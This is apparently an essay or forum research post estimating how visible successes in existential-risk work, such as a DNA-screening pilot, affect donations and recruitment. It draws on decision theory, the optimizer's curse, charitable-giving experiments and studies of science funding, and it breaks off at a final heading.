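People who work in a field tend to be more confident about it than outsiders, because people with less confidence in it usually work on something else. They will therefore nearly always calculate a positive value for a public test, and some of them will be wrong. To count the $3.5 million, an evaluator needs evidence that the donors lack, or a reason to think the donors have misread the evidence they have. The evaluator also has to use the same probability of a win throughout. Raising it to 0.26 raises the pilot's direct value from 0.018 to 0.026 basis points, and an evaluator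 who rejects 0.26 when calculating direct value can't consistently use it to predict donations.

Teams may also know more about themselves than donors do, which affects what would happen without the pilot. Kartik and colleagues model people who have some private information about their own quality and can pay to take a public test. The weakest people who still take it expect the result to lower buyers' opinion of them, because before the result buyers group them with stronger candidates. They take the test anyway because refusing would look worse. If donors expect team A to run its pilot, N in the formula is what they would give after noticing that the team had backed out, which may be less than they give today.

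### Why money moved is not the same as good done

The foundation that starts at 0.6 will presumably use the money for something else, so the field's expected loss of $33 million is probably a weaker argument for cancelling the pilot than it seems.

A theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 bears on how to value a visible win. Good proved that a coherent agent in Savage's decision theory always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it, as Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and Torsell finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. The idea is that people who have seen the evidence can still do whatever they would have done without it, and will change course only if the evidence makes something else look better.

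Suppose $50 million spent on the field removes 0.5 basis points of risk if the field is tractable and nothing if it isn't. Suppose also that the foundation's best alternative does as much good as removing 0.25 basis points either way. This would explain the cut-off, since the two uses of the money have the same expected value when the foundation puts the probability that the field is tractable at 0.5.

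Starting from 0.6, the foundation can expect to remove 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 basis points without the pilot. With the pilot, it has a 0.34 chance of a win, after which the grant is worth 0.441 basis points, and a 0.66 chance of a failure, after which it switches to the alternative worth 0.25. The expected total is 0.315. For a foundation that starts at 0.2, the same calculation gives 0.255, compared with 0.25 for the alternative alone.

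| Foundation's starting belief | Expected change in donations to the field | Expected gain from all the foundation's giving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | up $9 million | 0.005 basis points |
| 0.6 | down $33 million | 0.015 basis points |

The pilot that drives money away does three times as much good as the one that attracts it. If the foundation shares the evaluator's aims and beliefs, it is right to leave after a failure, and the evaluator should be glad it left, though a field's own fundraisers may disagree.

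Good's theorem applies only when the evidence is free and the decision maker updates on it properly, so the evaluator still has to subtract the pilot's cost. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to uncertain evidence, such as a news report that a donor only half trusts. But the theorem concerns the foundation's expectations about its own aims, so it doesn't guarantee any benefit to an evaluator who disagrees with the foundation about what is worth doing, or who expects it to misread a failure.

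Disagreement can also make the pilot more valuable. Suppose the evaluator rightly gives tractability 0.4 and the foundation gives it 0.2. The evaluator then puts the probability of a win at 0.26. After a win, the $50 million would be worth 0.385 basis points in the field, compared with 0.25 in the alternative. Multiplying the difference by the probability of a win gives an expected gain of 0.035 basis points, seven times the gain when both start at 0.2.

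### From dollars to basis points

When both start at 0.2, the expected $9 million does very little good because the win only just persuades the foundation. After a win, the foundation values the field at 0.278 basis points and the alternative at 0.25, so displacement cancels 90% of the benefit. Other donors may have worse alternatives. Suppose displacement cancels only half of the benefit for one such donor, and the field can remove a basis point of risk for $100 million after a win. The $9 million is worth 0.09 basis points before displacement and 0.045 after it. The pilot's direct value is its 0.18 chance of success multiplied by 0.1 basis points, or 0.018, so persuading the donor is worth two and a half times as much as the screening.

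At $1 billion per basis point the order reverses, because the donations are worth only 0.0045 basis points. The two effects are equal at $250 million per basis point. All three prices fall within Linch's range, so two funders could accept that range and still disagree about which effect is the main reason to fund the pilot.

Adding a cost of $2 million, which the funder could otherwise spend at the same price per basis point, completes the sum:

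| Price per basis point | Direct value | Signalling value | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.4 million | 0.018 | 0.833 | 0.370 | 0.481 |
| $100 million | 0.018 | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.043 |
| $1 billion | 0.018 | 0.0045 | 0.002 | 0.0205 |

The company's screening removes 0.1 basis points of risk however expensive other projects are, so its direct value stays the same. At $100 million, the pilot is slightly worse than the funder's other options on direct value alone, but clearly better once the donor's response is included. At $1 billion, it is worth funding either way. So signalling value matters most to people who think money can buy a lot of safety.

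The evaluator must value each donated dollar at what they expect it to be worth after a win. A win is evidence that the field is tractable, so the donor's money tends to arrive when it is most useful, and an average value from before the pilot would be too low. A large gift also changes the value of a dollar. NunoSempere points out that another billionaire could fund all the plausible technical research on AI safety, after which the threshold for that field would no longer apply. An evaluator can therefore use today's value per dollar for a few million dollars but probably not for a few billion.

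Then there is the delay. A gift may take a year to arrive and several more to become finished research, and a recruit may need years of training. Suppose the money takes five years to have any effect. If the danger falls evenly over the next century, 95% of it still lies ahead by then, so t is 0.95 and the delay hardly matters. If it falls evenly over the next eight years, t is 0.375. The signalling value at $100 million per basis point then drops from 0.045 to about 0.017, just below the direct value. (This assumes that the company starts screening immediately. If the pilot's direct benefits were also slow to arrive, they would need their own discount.)

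A win may also bring forward a gift that the donor would have made anyway. If the donor would have given the $50 million three years later, the evaluator can count only the benefit of having it early. That benefit could be most of the gift's value if the danger is close, and almost none of it if the danger is far off.

### Wins at the start of a long path

Most projects in the field involve more steps than a screening agreement. A new food for use after a nuclear war, like those ALLFED studies, might have to pass a feeding trial, go into mass production, enter a government's emergency plan and reach people in time. If each step independently has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all four is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. A successful feeding trial, which journalists could film and donors could taste, would raise that chance to 12.5%.

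If completing the whole path would remove one basis point of risk, the trial's success doubles the project's expected value from 0.0625 to 0.125 basis points, but the project will still probably fail. A donor who wants at least an even chance of protection should wait until the government has adopted the plan, when that chance reaches 50%.

The steps may not be independent, since a team that runs a good trial may also be good at dealing with governments. Suppose half of all teams complete each step with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, which keeps the average at 0.5. The chance of completing the whole path is then 20.6% at the outset and 41.1% after the first success. Both figures are higher than they would be if the steps were independent, but the first success still only doubles the chance. However the steps depend on one another, the probability of completing the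 path given the first step is the original probability divided by the probability of that step. If everyone was 90% sure that the trial would work, its success raises the chance of completing the whole path by only a ninth.

NunoSempere recommends estimating intermediate outputs, such as research papers, policy engagement and mentoring, in the hope that they are roughly proportional to final impact. On this path they wouldn't be, because the first success adds 6.25 percentage points to the chance of protection and the last adds 50. An evaluator who gives every completed step the same credit will overvalue the early ones, and a donor who makes the same mistake will give too much in response to them. The resulting gifts still belong in the estimate, but the evaluator should value them by what they will achieve, given the steps that remain.

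### The optimizer's curse

A funder with a long list of projects will want to pick the one with the highest estimated total, which creates a bias even if no individual estimate is biased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen project should turn out worse than its estimate on average, because picking the highest estimate favours projects whose value was overestimated.

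Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The funder chooses the project with the highest estimate, so the chosen project has an estimate at least as high as the truly best project's, and a true value no higher. Its error, which is its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best project's error. The best project's error averages zero, so the chosen project's error must average zero or more.

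The size of the disappointment depends on how many options there are and how much they differ. If three projects are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the winner's estimate will be too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely the errors spread). With ten projects, the average is 1.54. If the errors for projects like the pilot have a standard deviation of 0.02 basis points, the average overestimate is 0.017 basis points with three projects, nearly as much as the pilot's whole direct value, and 0.031 with ten.

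Differences between the projects' true values reduce the expected disappointment, though less than the original paper suggested. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in one of their simulations. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first published. The decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time in this case.

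Errors shared by all the projects do less damage than errors specific to one. If a funder uses the same price per basis point for every project's signalling value, a mistake in the price will raise or lower all the values together, though too high a price will still favour the more visible projects. Errors in guessing how a particular foundation will react to a particular win are not shared in this way. These guesses are also among the least certain numbers in the estimate, and the optimizer's curse is worse when some options are much more uncertain than others.

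*The best cause will disappoint you*, by the forum writer titotal, demonstrates this with a simulation of thirty imaginary charities. Their true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. Half were "grounded", with estimation errors of 50 lives, and half were "speculative", with errors of 200. The speculative charities were no better on average, but one of them had the highest estimate in 93% of the runs, and it was usually the wrong choice. Choosing the grounded charity with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the charity with the highest estimate overall.

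*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the "curse" makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't make the decision a bad one. That is right when all the options are about equally uncertain, because the option with the highest estimate is then still the best bet. It doesn't hold for titotal's list, which mixes options with different levels of uncertainty. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, citing work by Denrell and Liu, worries that comparisons between AI-safety research and cash transfers have the same problem.

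Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is the value the evaluator would have expected before doing the analysis. In their simplest case, the final figure is a weighted average of the two:

final figure = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior, where w = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

For titotal's grounded charities, w is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5²), or 0.8. With a prior of zero, an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. For the speculative charities, w is 1 ÷ (1 + 2²), or 0.2, so a speculative charity needs an estimate four times as high as a grounded charity's to tie with it. After this correction, the choice was a grounded charity in 90% of simulation runs and was correct in 75%.

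An evaluator could adjust both of the pilot's benefits in the same way, by shrinking each estimate toward a prior. Suppose both priors are zero, the errors are unrelated, and the estimates get weights of 0.8 for direct value and 0.2 for signalling value. The direct value then falls from 0.018 to 0.0144 basis points, and the signalling value from 0.045 to 0.009. Subtracting the cost, which is 0.02 basis points at $100 million per basis point, leaves a total of 0.0034 instead of 0.043. The pilot is still barely worth funding, but most of its benefit now comes from the screening.

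These weights are only illustrations, and real ones would be hard to find. titotal notes that evaluators never observe the true spread of charities' effects or of their own errors, and that a bad correction could make matters worse. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* applies Smith and Winkler's remedy to a hypothetical estimate for work on AI risk. A commenter there asks which prior to use, and suspects that simply trusting an argument less the more steps it has might have a similar effect. Statisticians can sometimes estimate these spreads from the data. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a model that uses results from other experiments to decide how much to shrink each experiment's estimate. That requires a set of comparable results, which existential-risk work mostly lacks.

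A prior of zero is easier to defend for signalling value than for most things, because the expected signalling value is zero when a Bayesian audience gives in proportion to its belief. An evaluator who knows of a funder close to its cut-off has grounds for a different prior. Anyone who has already reduced the estimate for the same source of error should not reduce it again in full. For example, the charity evaluator GiveWell multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13, largely because the evidence comes from follow-ups to a single experiment, and titotal thinks that adding a separate correction for the curse would be a mistake.

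Evaluators can check part of the signalling term. Nobody will ever observe the basis points of risk reduction, but a funder can write down how much money it expects a win or a failure to move, wait two years and compare the forecast with the donations. Twenty or thirty such comparisons would give a rough idea of the spread of the forecast errors and of how much weight the next forecast deserves.

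## How donors respond to demonstrated success

A funder that has no such record yet can base its first forecasts on studies of charitable giving, though the main ones concern other causes and many test something other than success. If a team announces that DNA companies have started screening, donors learn that its work succeeded, but a grant from a well-known foundation shows them that someone else was willing to pay for it. A press release often contains both pieces of news, so the team may credit the screening with gifts that the foundation's name attracted.

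### What an early gift can reveal

Fundraisers like to announce large early gifts, although under standard theory they had no reason to. In that theory, a first donor who can commit to giving only once can give a little and leave the rest to everyone else. Vesterlund (2002), in *The informational value of sequential fundraising*, explains the practice by assuming that donors don't know whether the charity is any good.

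Her model has two donors and a charity that is equally likely to be useful or useless. Each donor's satisfaction is the square root of the money they keep plus, if the charity is useful, the square root of the total donated. If each donor has $300 and both know that the charity is useful, each gives $100. If neither knows whether it is, each gives about $33, and a useless charity raises as much as a useful one.

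The first donor can pay to find out how good the charity is. If the charity has promised to announce the first gift, the second donor can work out from the size of that gift what the first donor learned. Vesterlund shows that a useful charity may raise more this way than the $200 it would get if everyone already knew its quality.

In *Leadership Giving in Charitable Fund-Raising* (Andreoni, 2006), the first donor gives extra in order to be believed. Projects may be bad, mediocre or excellent. A donor who has found a project mediocre would still like others to think it excellent, because they would then give more to something the first donor also benefits from. An ordinary gift is therefore weak evidence of quality, and the leader has to give more than anyone would if the project's quality were public. The richest donor leads because they can do this at the least sacrifice. If people don't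 know how much it would cost others to investigate, everyone may wait for someone else to go first. In the model in *After You* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2003), total giving is higher when the informed donor decides first, because the other donor copies them.

In these models, followers see only that an informed person gave money, not whether the charity achieved anything. A grant from a respected funder could therefore persuade others to give even in a field with no visible wins, which may partly explain how existential-risk work has grown with few visible wins.

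### Seed money and a famous name

List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, tested how early gifts affect later donations in a real campaign. They wrote to 3,000 fairly wealthy households in central Florida, asking for money to buy computers, at $3,000 each, for a new environmental policy centre. The centre had not opened, so it had no results to show. The letters said that it had already raised 10%, 33% or 67% of the price of a computer, and half of them promised a refund if the appeal fell short.

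| Money already raised | Gifts per 1,000 letters | Total given |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37 | $581 |
| 33% | 64 | $1,668 |
| 67% | 82 | $3,260 |

Raising the seed money from 10% to 67% of the campaign's goal multiplied donations by 5.6. More people gave, and the average gift rose from about $16 to about $40. But the two campaigns with the most seed money started with $3,400 more than the two with the least, and received only $2,679 more in donations. A fundraiser who had to find the extra seed money would not recover it from the additional gifts, though the seed money would still help buy the computers the campaign was meant to fund.

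Donors may have wanted to be sure that the centre would reach its target. This can't be the whole explanation, because a refund removes the risk of paying towards a computer that the centre never buys, and seed money worked about as well with refunds as without them. List and Lucking-Reiley think donors may have taken the seed money as a sign of quality, as in Vesterlund's model. The seed money may also have suggested how much to give. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

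A charity can also use a large gift to match other people's donations. In theory, this should raise more than using the gift as seed money, because it makes each donor's dollar go further, but experiments have found otherwise. *Informative fundraising* (Krasteva and Saboury, 2018) suggests that donors judge a charity's quality by whether it chooses matching or seed money, as well as by the size of the gift.

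Donors also respond to who else is giving. For *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People’s Donations* (2014), Karlan and List sent letters to 61,483 people who had never given to TechnoServe, a charity that helps poor farmers and entrepreneurs. Every letter offered a match of $2 for each dollar donated. Half named the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation as the matching donor, and the other half mentioned only an anonymous donor.

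Naming the foundation raised the average donation per letter from $0.29 to $0.41, about 42%, and the share of people who gave from 0.9% to 1.1%. The increase in donations was proportionally large but small in dollars, since the 30,740 letters that named the foundation raised only about $3,750 more than the others. People who had seen the name also gave more often over the following year, after the match had ended. Karlan and List take this as evidence that donors had learned something lasting about TechnoServe's quality, though they acknowledge that people who give once may be more likely to give again for other reasons.

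The Gates Foundation's name had no detectable effect on people whose addresses came from charities outside poverty relief. In a separate survey of 1,000 Americans, 43% of those who gave to international poverty charities knew what kinds of causes the foundation supported, compared with 28% of other respondents. Endorsements seem to work mainly on people who know the endorser. A biosecurity grant from a foundation that specialises in existential risk might impress other specialists but not the general public.

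Official ratings can have a similar effect. *Analytical (impact) information → generosity*, Reinstein's critical review of this research, describes a study by the economist Barış Yörük of the charity-rating website Charity Navigator. The site converts a continuous score into stars, so Yörük could compare charities just above a cut-off with almost identical ones just below it. An extra star increased donations to smaller, lesser-known charities by 19.5%. But the stars do not measure how much good a charity does per dollar, so that may not be what donors were rewarding.

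### Successes handed out at random

Good projects tend to attract support, so it is hard to tell whether an early success causes later ones. In *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014) addressed this problem by giving successes to people at random. They picked 200 new projects with no backers on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and gave money to 100 of them. According to the State University of New York, 70% of those 100 attracted more donations, compared with 35% of the others.

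In one experiment, researchers funded projects chosen by lot, so the funded projects were no better on average than the rest. The funding still doubled a project's chance of further support. Later donors may have guessed that the first backer knew something, or may just have preferred not to be first. If existential-risk donors behave similarly, some of the money that follows a visible win will come whether or not the win is good evidence about the team.

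The results for petitions were less clear. The same researchers added a dozen signatures to 100 of 200 petitions on change.org and found no significant effect on later signing. In a 2016 replication, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues posted 400 petitions that were much more alike and varied the number of added signatures over a wider range. This time, the more signatures a petition started with, the more it later collected.

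For an evaluator, it matters whether the effect shrinks as the boost gets bigger or as time passes. In the 2014 experiments, a larger initial boost did little more than a small one. Time seems to have mattered less. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (2025) reports that, across four settings, the early successes multiplied later success by a roughly constant factor, and compares this to a Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue. Each time a ball is drawn at random, it is put back with another of the same colour. If the first ball drawn is red, two thirds of the balls are then red, and on average the share stays at two thirds however many more draws are made.

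This would mean that a team's second visible win adds less than its first, but that the benefit of the first can last. It may not last for existential-risk work, because a newspaper story about DNA screening is soon forgotten, while every visitor to a Kickstarter page can see how much the project has raised.

### Evidence that the work succeeded

These experiments all tested how donors respond to support from other people. Reinstein found only one large field experiment that came close to testing how they respond to evidence of a charity's effectiveness, and its results were mixed. Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood reported that experiment in 2017. It used a mailing for Freedom from Hunger, a charity that combines small loans with business education. Some donors received a letter with an emotional passage about a woman named Sebastiana, who hoped to buy land for her children. Others received a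 letter with a summary of scientific research in its place, showing that the programme raised women's profits.

Overall, the scientific letter made almost no difference. About 14% of recipients gave, and the letter barely changed that share. The average donation was $2.35 higher, on an average of $14.17, but the standard error was $1.98, so the increase could easily be chance. When Karlan and Wood limited the influence of a few very large gifts, the difference fell to minus 7 cents, with a standard error of 82 cents. That estimate makes an overall effect of more than about 15% in either direction unlikely.

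The average may combine two opposite effects. People who had made large gifts before gave more after reading about the research, and those who had made small gifts gave less. That would be encouraging for existential risk, where large donors matter most. But Karlan and Wood had not registered this comparison before the experiment, and dividing donors into groups afterwards can produce differences that are due to chance. The emotional text was also removed when the science was added, so small donors may have given less because they missed Sebastiana's story rather than because they disliked the evidence. The scientific text gave no figure for the benefit per dollar, and Reinstein suspects that Yale's name may have influenced some readers.

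Smaller experiments don't settle the question:

- In 2007, Linda Parsons varied the letters in an appeal for an AIDS charity in Houston. Favourable figures on how it spent its money nearly tripled the odds that an earlier donor would give, but information about what the charity had accomplished had no clear effect. The study was probably too small to detect a modest one.
- The same year, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that people gave less to a named girl in need when they also saw statistics about the wider problem.
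- Across six experiments published in 2020, Robin Bergh and Reinstein found that information about a charity's efficiency or effectiveness had an effect close to zero.

A 2020 study that Reinstein reviews is closer to the situation of a team that publishes its results, though the choices were hypothetical. Participants divided an imaginary $100 between a particular health charity and another charity. Some read that a study had found the health charity had no impact, while others read that it saved a life for every $2,000, a realistic figure, or for every $150, an implausible one. A control group read nothing about impact. The health charity received the most from participants who saw the $150 figure, followed by those who saw the $2,000 figure, those who read nothing about impact, and those who read that it had none. The difference between the $2,000 group and the control group was not statistically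 significant, though it could have been as large as 15 percentage points.

If real donors behave this way, an honest account of a modest success may raise little money, which gives teams a reason to exaggerate. A project that lowers existential risk by a hundredth of a basis point could be an excellent use of money and still sound unimpressive to a lay donor.

Donors to existential-risk work may be unusual. Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked members of the public and self-described effective altruists to make hypothetical donations. The public held several misconceptions about charities and gave more effectively once these were corrected, though some people still preferred less effective options. The effective altruists gave effectively from the start. Donors like them might respond to good evidence more strongly than the recipients of a charity's mailing, but they might also know about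 a success before anyone announces it.

Reinstein and his colleagues plan to combine the earlier studies with new field experiments covering two charities and three campaigns. This should produce a better estimate for ordinary charitable appeals. Evaluators would still have to decide how far it applies to a foundation that reads technical reports before making a grant.

### Donors who need never find out

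Donors to charities rarely learn exactly what their money did. Niehaus (2017), in *A Theory of Good Intentions*, builds a model in which many of them prefer not to know. Their satisfaction depends on what they believe their gift achieved, so they adopt the most pleasant belief the facts allow. They can't ignore a report that the money was stolen, but if they hear nothing, they assume that all went well.

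Say a project has a 30% chance of working. If nobody ever checks, the donor in Niehaus's model can enjoy the thought that it worked. If a public test will show whether it did, the donor knows there is a 70% chance of disappointment, and the gift becomes less attractive. The charity therefore loses money by agreeing to the test, even though the donor judges the odds of bad news correctly.

Niehaus supports the model with evidence that donors seldom look for information. Only about 3% say they have compared the effectiveness of different charities. In one laboratory experiment, only 56% of people dividing money took a free opportunity to see how their choice would affect the recipient. The Hewlett Foundation said it ended an eight-year, $12 million effort to promote evidence-based giving because most donors weren't looking for the evidence.

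Existential-risk work is an extreme case, since nobody can observe the reduction in risk. On Niehaus's model, the shortage of visible wins would not trouble existing donors, because they already believe that their gifts help. They would gain little from a success that confirmed that belief and would lose it if they saw a failure. The model suggests that people who don't yet give would be easier to persuade. Some of them care about the outcome but would rather believe that the danger is small, so evidence of danger might move them more than evidence of success.

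The model also weakens an earlier argument in favour of public tests. The foundation that abandoned the field after a failed pilot did more good because it moved its money to a better use, but a donor in Niehaus's model might stop giving altogether. Niehaus warns that correcting donors' beliefs can reduce their generosity enough to leave the people they meant to help worse off.

But this model fits some donors badly. The forum user who asked for examples of reduced existential risk was looking for evidence that could have been disappointing, and so are funders who pay for evaluations. A team's public announcement may therefore have a quite different effect from its report to a professional grantmaker.

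### When one foundation supplies most of the money

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, spoke to more than 25 people, most of them senior managers or researchers working on catastrophic risks, at two conferences in early 2024. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (Todd, 2024) summarises their views without naming them. They thought funding had become much more concentrated under Open Philanthropy, and that donors had less money than before while AI safety offered far more opportunities to spend it.

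In a field like this, small donors' reactions matter less than the experiments might suggest. A team with a budget of $10 million might get $9 million from one foundation and the rest from small donors. If those small donors responded as strongly to a visible win as TechnoServe's donors did to the Gates name, they would give $420,000 more. The foundation could provide the same amount by raising its grant by less than 5%.

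Vesterlund's model suggests that such a foundation would react differently, because it resembles the first donor, who pays to investigate, while the small donors follow. Its staff may have read the team's reports and spoken to the DNA companies months before the public announcement, so that the win would not surprise them. The small donors may then respond more to the foundation's grant than to the screening itself. An evaluator who attributes both the grant and the small donations to the visible win will overestimate its signalling value.

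Even if a foundation already believed in a project, a public success might still make the grant easier to defend or quicker to approve. Todd mentions that Open Philanthropy had to consider public relations and lacked the staff to pursue every worthwhile grant. How much a success matters depends on how close the foundation already is to funding the project, which an experiment on thousands of small donors can't measure.

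Very large early gifts may also discourage other donors. List and Lucking-Reiley expected donations to fall as seed money approached 100% of the target, since little would be left to pay for. If small donors assume that one foundation will fund anything good, they may respond to a success by leaving the next project to that foundation.

### The collapse of FTX

The field also had a very visible failure when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the largest donors to effective altruism and existential-risk work, and a court later convicted him of fraud. Many of the people Todd spoke to said communications had become the biggest problem for both effective altruism and AI safety. Todd also reports that talking directly about AI safety was bringing in more people than talking about effective altruism, and that some groups had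 changed their approach in response.

The rise in funding concentration after FTX's collapse doesn't by itself show how donors respond to bad news, because the field lost FTX's own money as well as some of its reputation. Losing that money would have made funding more concentrated even if no other donor had changed their mind. Suppose that of every $100 the field received, $50 had come from Open Philanthropy, $30 from FTX and $20 from everyone else. Without FTX, Open Philanthropy's share rises from 50% to 71%. If the other donors then halve their giving in disgust, it rises to 83%. Only the second increase is a response to the news, and to measure it we would need to know what the other donors gave before and after the collapse.

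Even a fall in the other donors' giving would be hard to interpret. Some may have lost money when cryptocurrency prices fell. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX collapsed, which brought AI safety new attention just as effective altruism was losing credibility. Comparing surveys from before and after November 2022 would therefore mix the effects of both events. Asking people directly whether FTX had reduced their trust would help, but what they say about their trust may not match whether they keep giving.

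FTX was also a different kind of failure from an unsuccessful pilot. The fraud was evidence about a donor's honesty, and perhaps about the judgement of those who took his money, but not about whether DNA screening works. One donor quoted by Niehaus says, "unless there is a scandal, you assume they are doing well with your money". This donor might stop giving to a charity after a scandal yet never hear about a failed project. Using the reaction to FTX as the value of F in the formula would probably overstate the damage from an ordinary failure.

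### Where the attracted money comes from

None of the mailing experiments shows how much of the money was new. List and Lucking-Reiley counted only gifts to the environmental centre, and Karlan and List only gifts to TechnoServe. Karlan and List's later data make it unlikely that people had brought forward gifts they would have made to TechnoServe within the year. But the people mailed were on the list because they gave to other charities, and those charities may have received less as a result.

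Donors don't always move their money to wherever it goes furthest. In a 2011 experiment that Reinstein describes, the economist Clair Null let people divide $100 among several charities and then offered a better match on gifts to one of them. Many kept giving to the others, and some gave less to the charity with the better match. A visible win might likewise draw only part of a donor's budget away from other causes. The imaginary $100 in the 2020 study is less helpful here, because participants had to give it all away, so every dollar one charity gained came from the other.

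The value a new gift adds depends heavily on how the money was previously used. Suppose the $10 million that the DNA safeguard attracted reduces existential risk by 0.1 basis points, averting 80,000 expected deaths among people now alive. By the earlier estimate, global health charities would need $3.5 billion to save as many lives as a one-basis-point reduction, which is a cost of about $4,400 per life.

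| Previous use of the $10 million | What it would have achieved | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Luxuries | almost nothing for others | about 0% |
| Global health | about 2,300 lives saved | 3% |
| A weaker existential-risk project | 0.05 basis points removed | 50% |
| An equally good existential-risk project | 0.1 basis points removed | 100% |

The global health figure depends heavily on the price of reducing risk. At $1 billion per basis point instead of $100 million, displacement would be 29%. Above $3.5 billion, the gift would do more good if it stayed in global health, at least counting only people alive today. Critics who doubt that anyone can lower existential risk would say the gift already does more good in global health, so in their view a persuasive win does harm.

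A gift can also displace money without taking it from another charity. Suppose the new donor gives the $10 million to a project that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded. Open Philanthropy can then spend its $10 million elsewhere. If its next best grant removes only 0.04 basis points of risk, the new donor's gift has reduced risk by 0.04 basis points, although the project they chose removes 0.1. The more one funder dominates a field, the more often this is likely to happen.

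Todd nevertheless suggests that $1 billion in a separate foundation could be worth several times as much as the same sum added to Open Philanthropy. A commenter on his post asked how this could be true unless Open Philanthropy was choosing its grants very badly. Todd replied that the new foundation would have only 5% as much capital, so it would need to find only one grant that Open Philanthropy had missed for every 20 that Open Philanthropy made. If these grants were twice as good as Open Philanthropy's marginal ones, the money would be worth twice as much. He also argued that a second funder would improve decisions across the field and make its jobs more attractive, because careers would no longer depend on so few people.

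Another commenter thought that finding such grants consistently was "a tall order", and that the new foundation would end up paying for many things that Open Philanthropy would have funded anyway. Todd agreed that there would be some overlap. His argument is more convincing for a donor who judges projects independently than for one who follows a famous success, since Open Philanthropy is unlikely to have missed the project behind it.

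## How visible success affects recruitment

A donor can respond to a visible win in an afternoon, but a biologist who joins the field because of it has to hear about it, change their mind about the field, apply for a job, get one and stay long enough to be useful. Suppose 10,000 biologists and engineers hear that DNA companies have started screening their orders. If 5% of them change their minds, 20% of those apply, 25% of the applicants get jobs and 80% of the new staff stay for five years, the win produces 20 lasting recruits. Errors in these estimates multiply, so if all four percentages were half as large, the win would produce only about one recruit.

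Nobody appears to have followed people through all these steps after a success in existential-risk work. Studies of ordinary science cover the later steps by measuring who applies for grants, who starts publishing on a topic and who stays, but they don't measure what the newcomers had heard or whether it changed their minds.

### Who enters a field after a success

Scientific prizes are the closest comparison to a visible win. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) linked 405 prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, to the topics on which the winners had published most. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown at the same rate for the ten years before the prize. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were gaining 37% more new researchers than the matched topics and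 keeping 55% more of their existing ones. Nearly half of the newcomers were publishing their first paper.

A prize usually comes some years after the discovery, so these figures may be better evidence about publicity than a study of the breakthroughs themselves would be. On average, more people entered a topic after a prize, although some scholars had expected prizes to put people off by suggesting that the best work was already done. But Jin and colleagues call the relationship non-causal. Prize committees may be good at spotting topics that are about to grow anyway.

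The comparison also can't show how many of the newcomers were new to science. Suppose a prizewinning topic and its five matched topics would each have attracted 100 people. If 20 of the 500 people bound for the matched topics choose the prizewinning one instead, it gets 120 and the others average 96. The prizewinning topic then has a 25% advantage, although science as a whole has gained nobody.

Established scientists are harder than students to move to a new topic. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), the economist Kyle Myers used scientists' decisions about whether to apply for this money to estimate that they would want roughly $4 million in expected funding to change their work by 30%. The scientists who won these grants shifted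 towards the funder's topic, but the effect faded after four or five years.

Scientists' decisions to apply depended much less on money than on how close the topic was to their existing work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity had about 100 times as much effect as being at the 80th percentile. A visible win could convince a cancer biologist that biosecurity is worthwhile, but they might still lack the right skills, equipment and collaborators. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) describes a study that found a disadvantage to "pivoting" outside one's expertise, so scientists who switch may be less useful at first.

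The $4 million also pays for research, so it isn't just a fee for switching. Myers (2020) finds in *The Elasticity of Science* that the scientists who pursue targeted grants tend to be more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost. Still, the estimate suggests that a win will mostly attract people already close to the field or too early in their careers to have much to give up.

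### Who stays

Success can also keep people in a field. The main funder of young Dutch scientists ranks recent PhDs who apply for grants of up to €250,000 and funds everyone above a cut-off. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants just above the cut-off with those just below, as Yörük did with charities' star ratings.

| | Just missed the grant | Just won it |
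|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Were full professors 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

The winners didn't publish more or receive more citations than the others afterwards. Part of the gap arose because some people who missed the first grant stopped applying. If those who missed it had applied as often as the winners, with the same success rate as before, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%. Most of those who stopped applying had not left academia or moved abroad.

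The Dutch result may be unusually large. In data from 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America, about 20% of those who narrowly won early funding got later funding, compared with 18% of those who narrowly missed it, a difference that could be due to chance. Winners were again more likely to apply a second time.

These studies concern people's own success rather than success they read about. They suggest that a win helps keep a team working, and that failure can drive away people who were nearly as good as the winners.

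### Wins or warnings?

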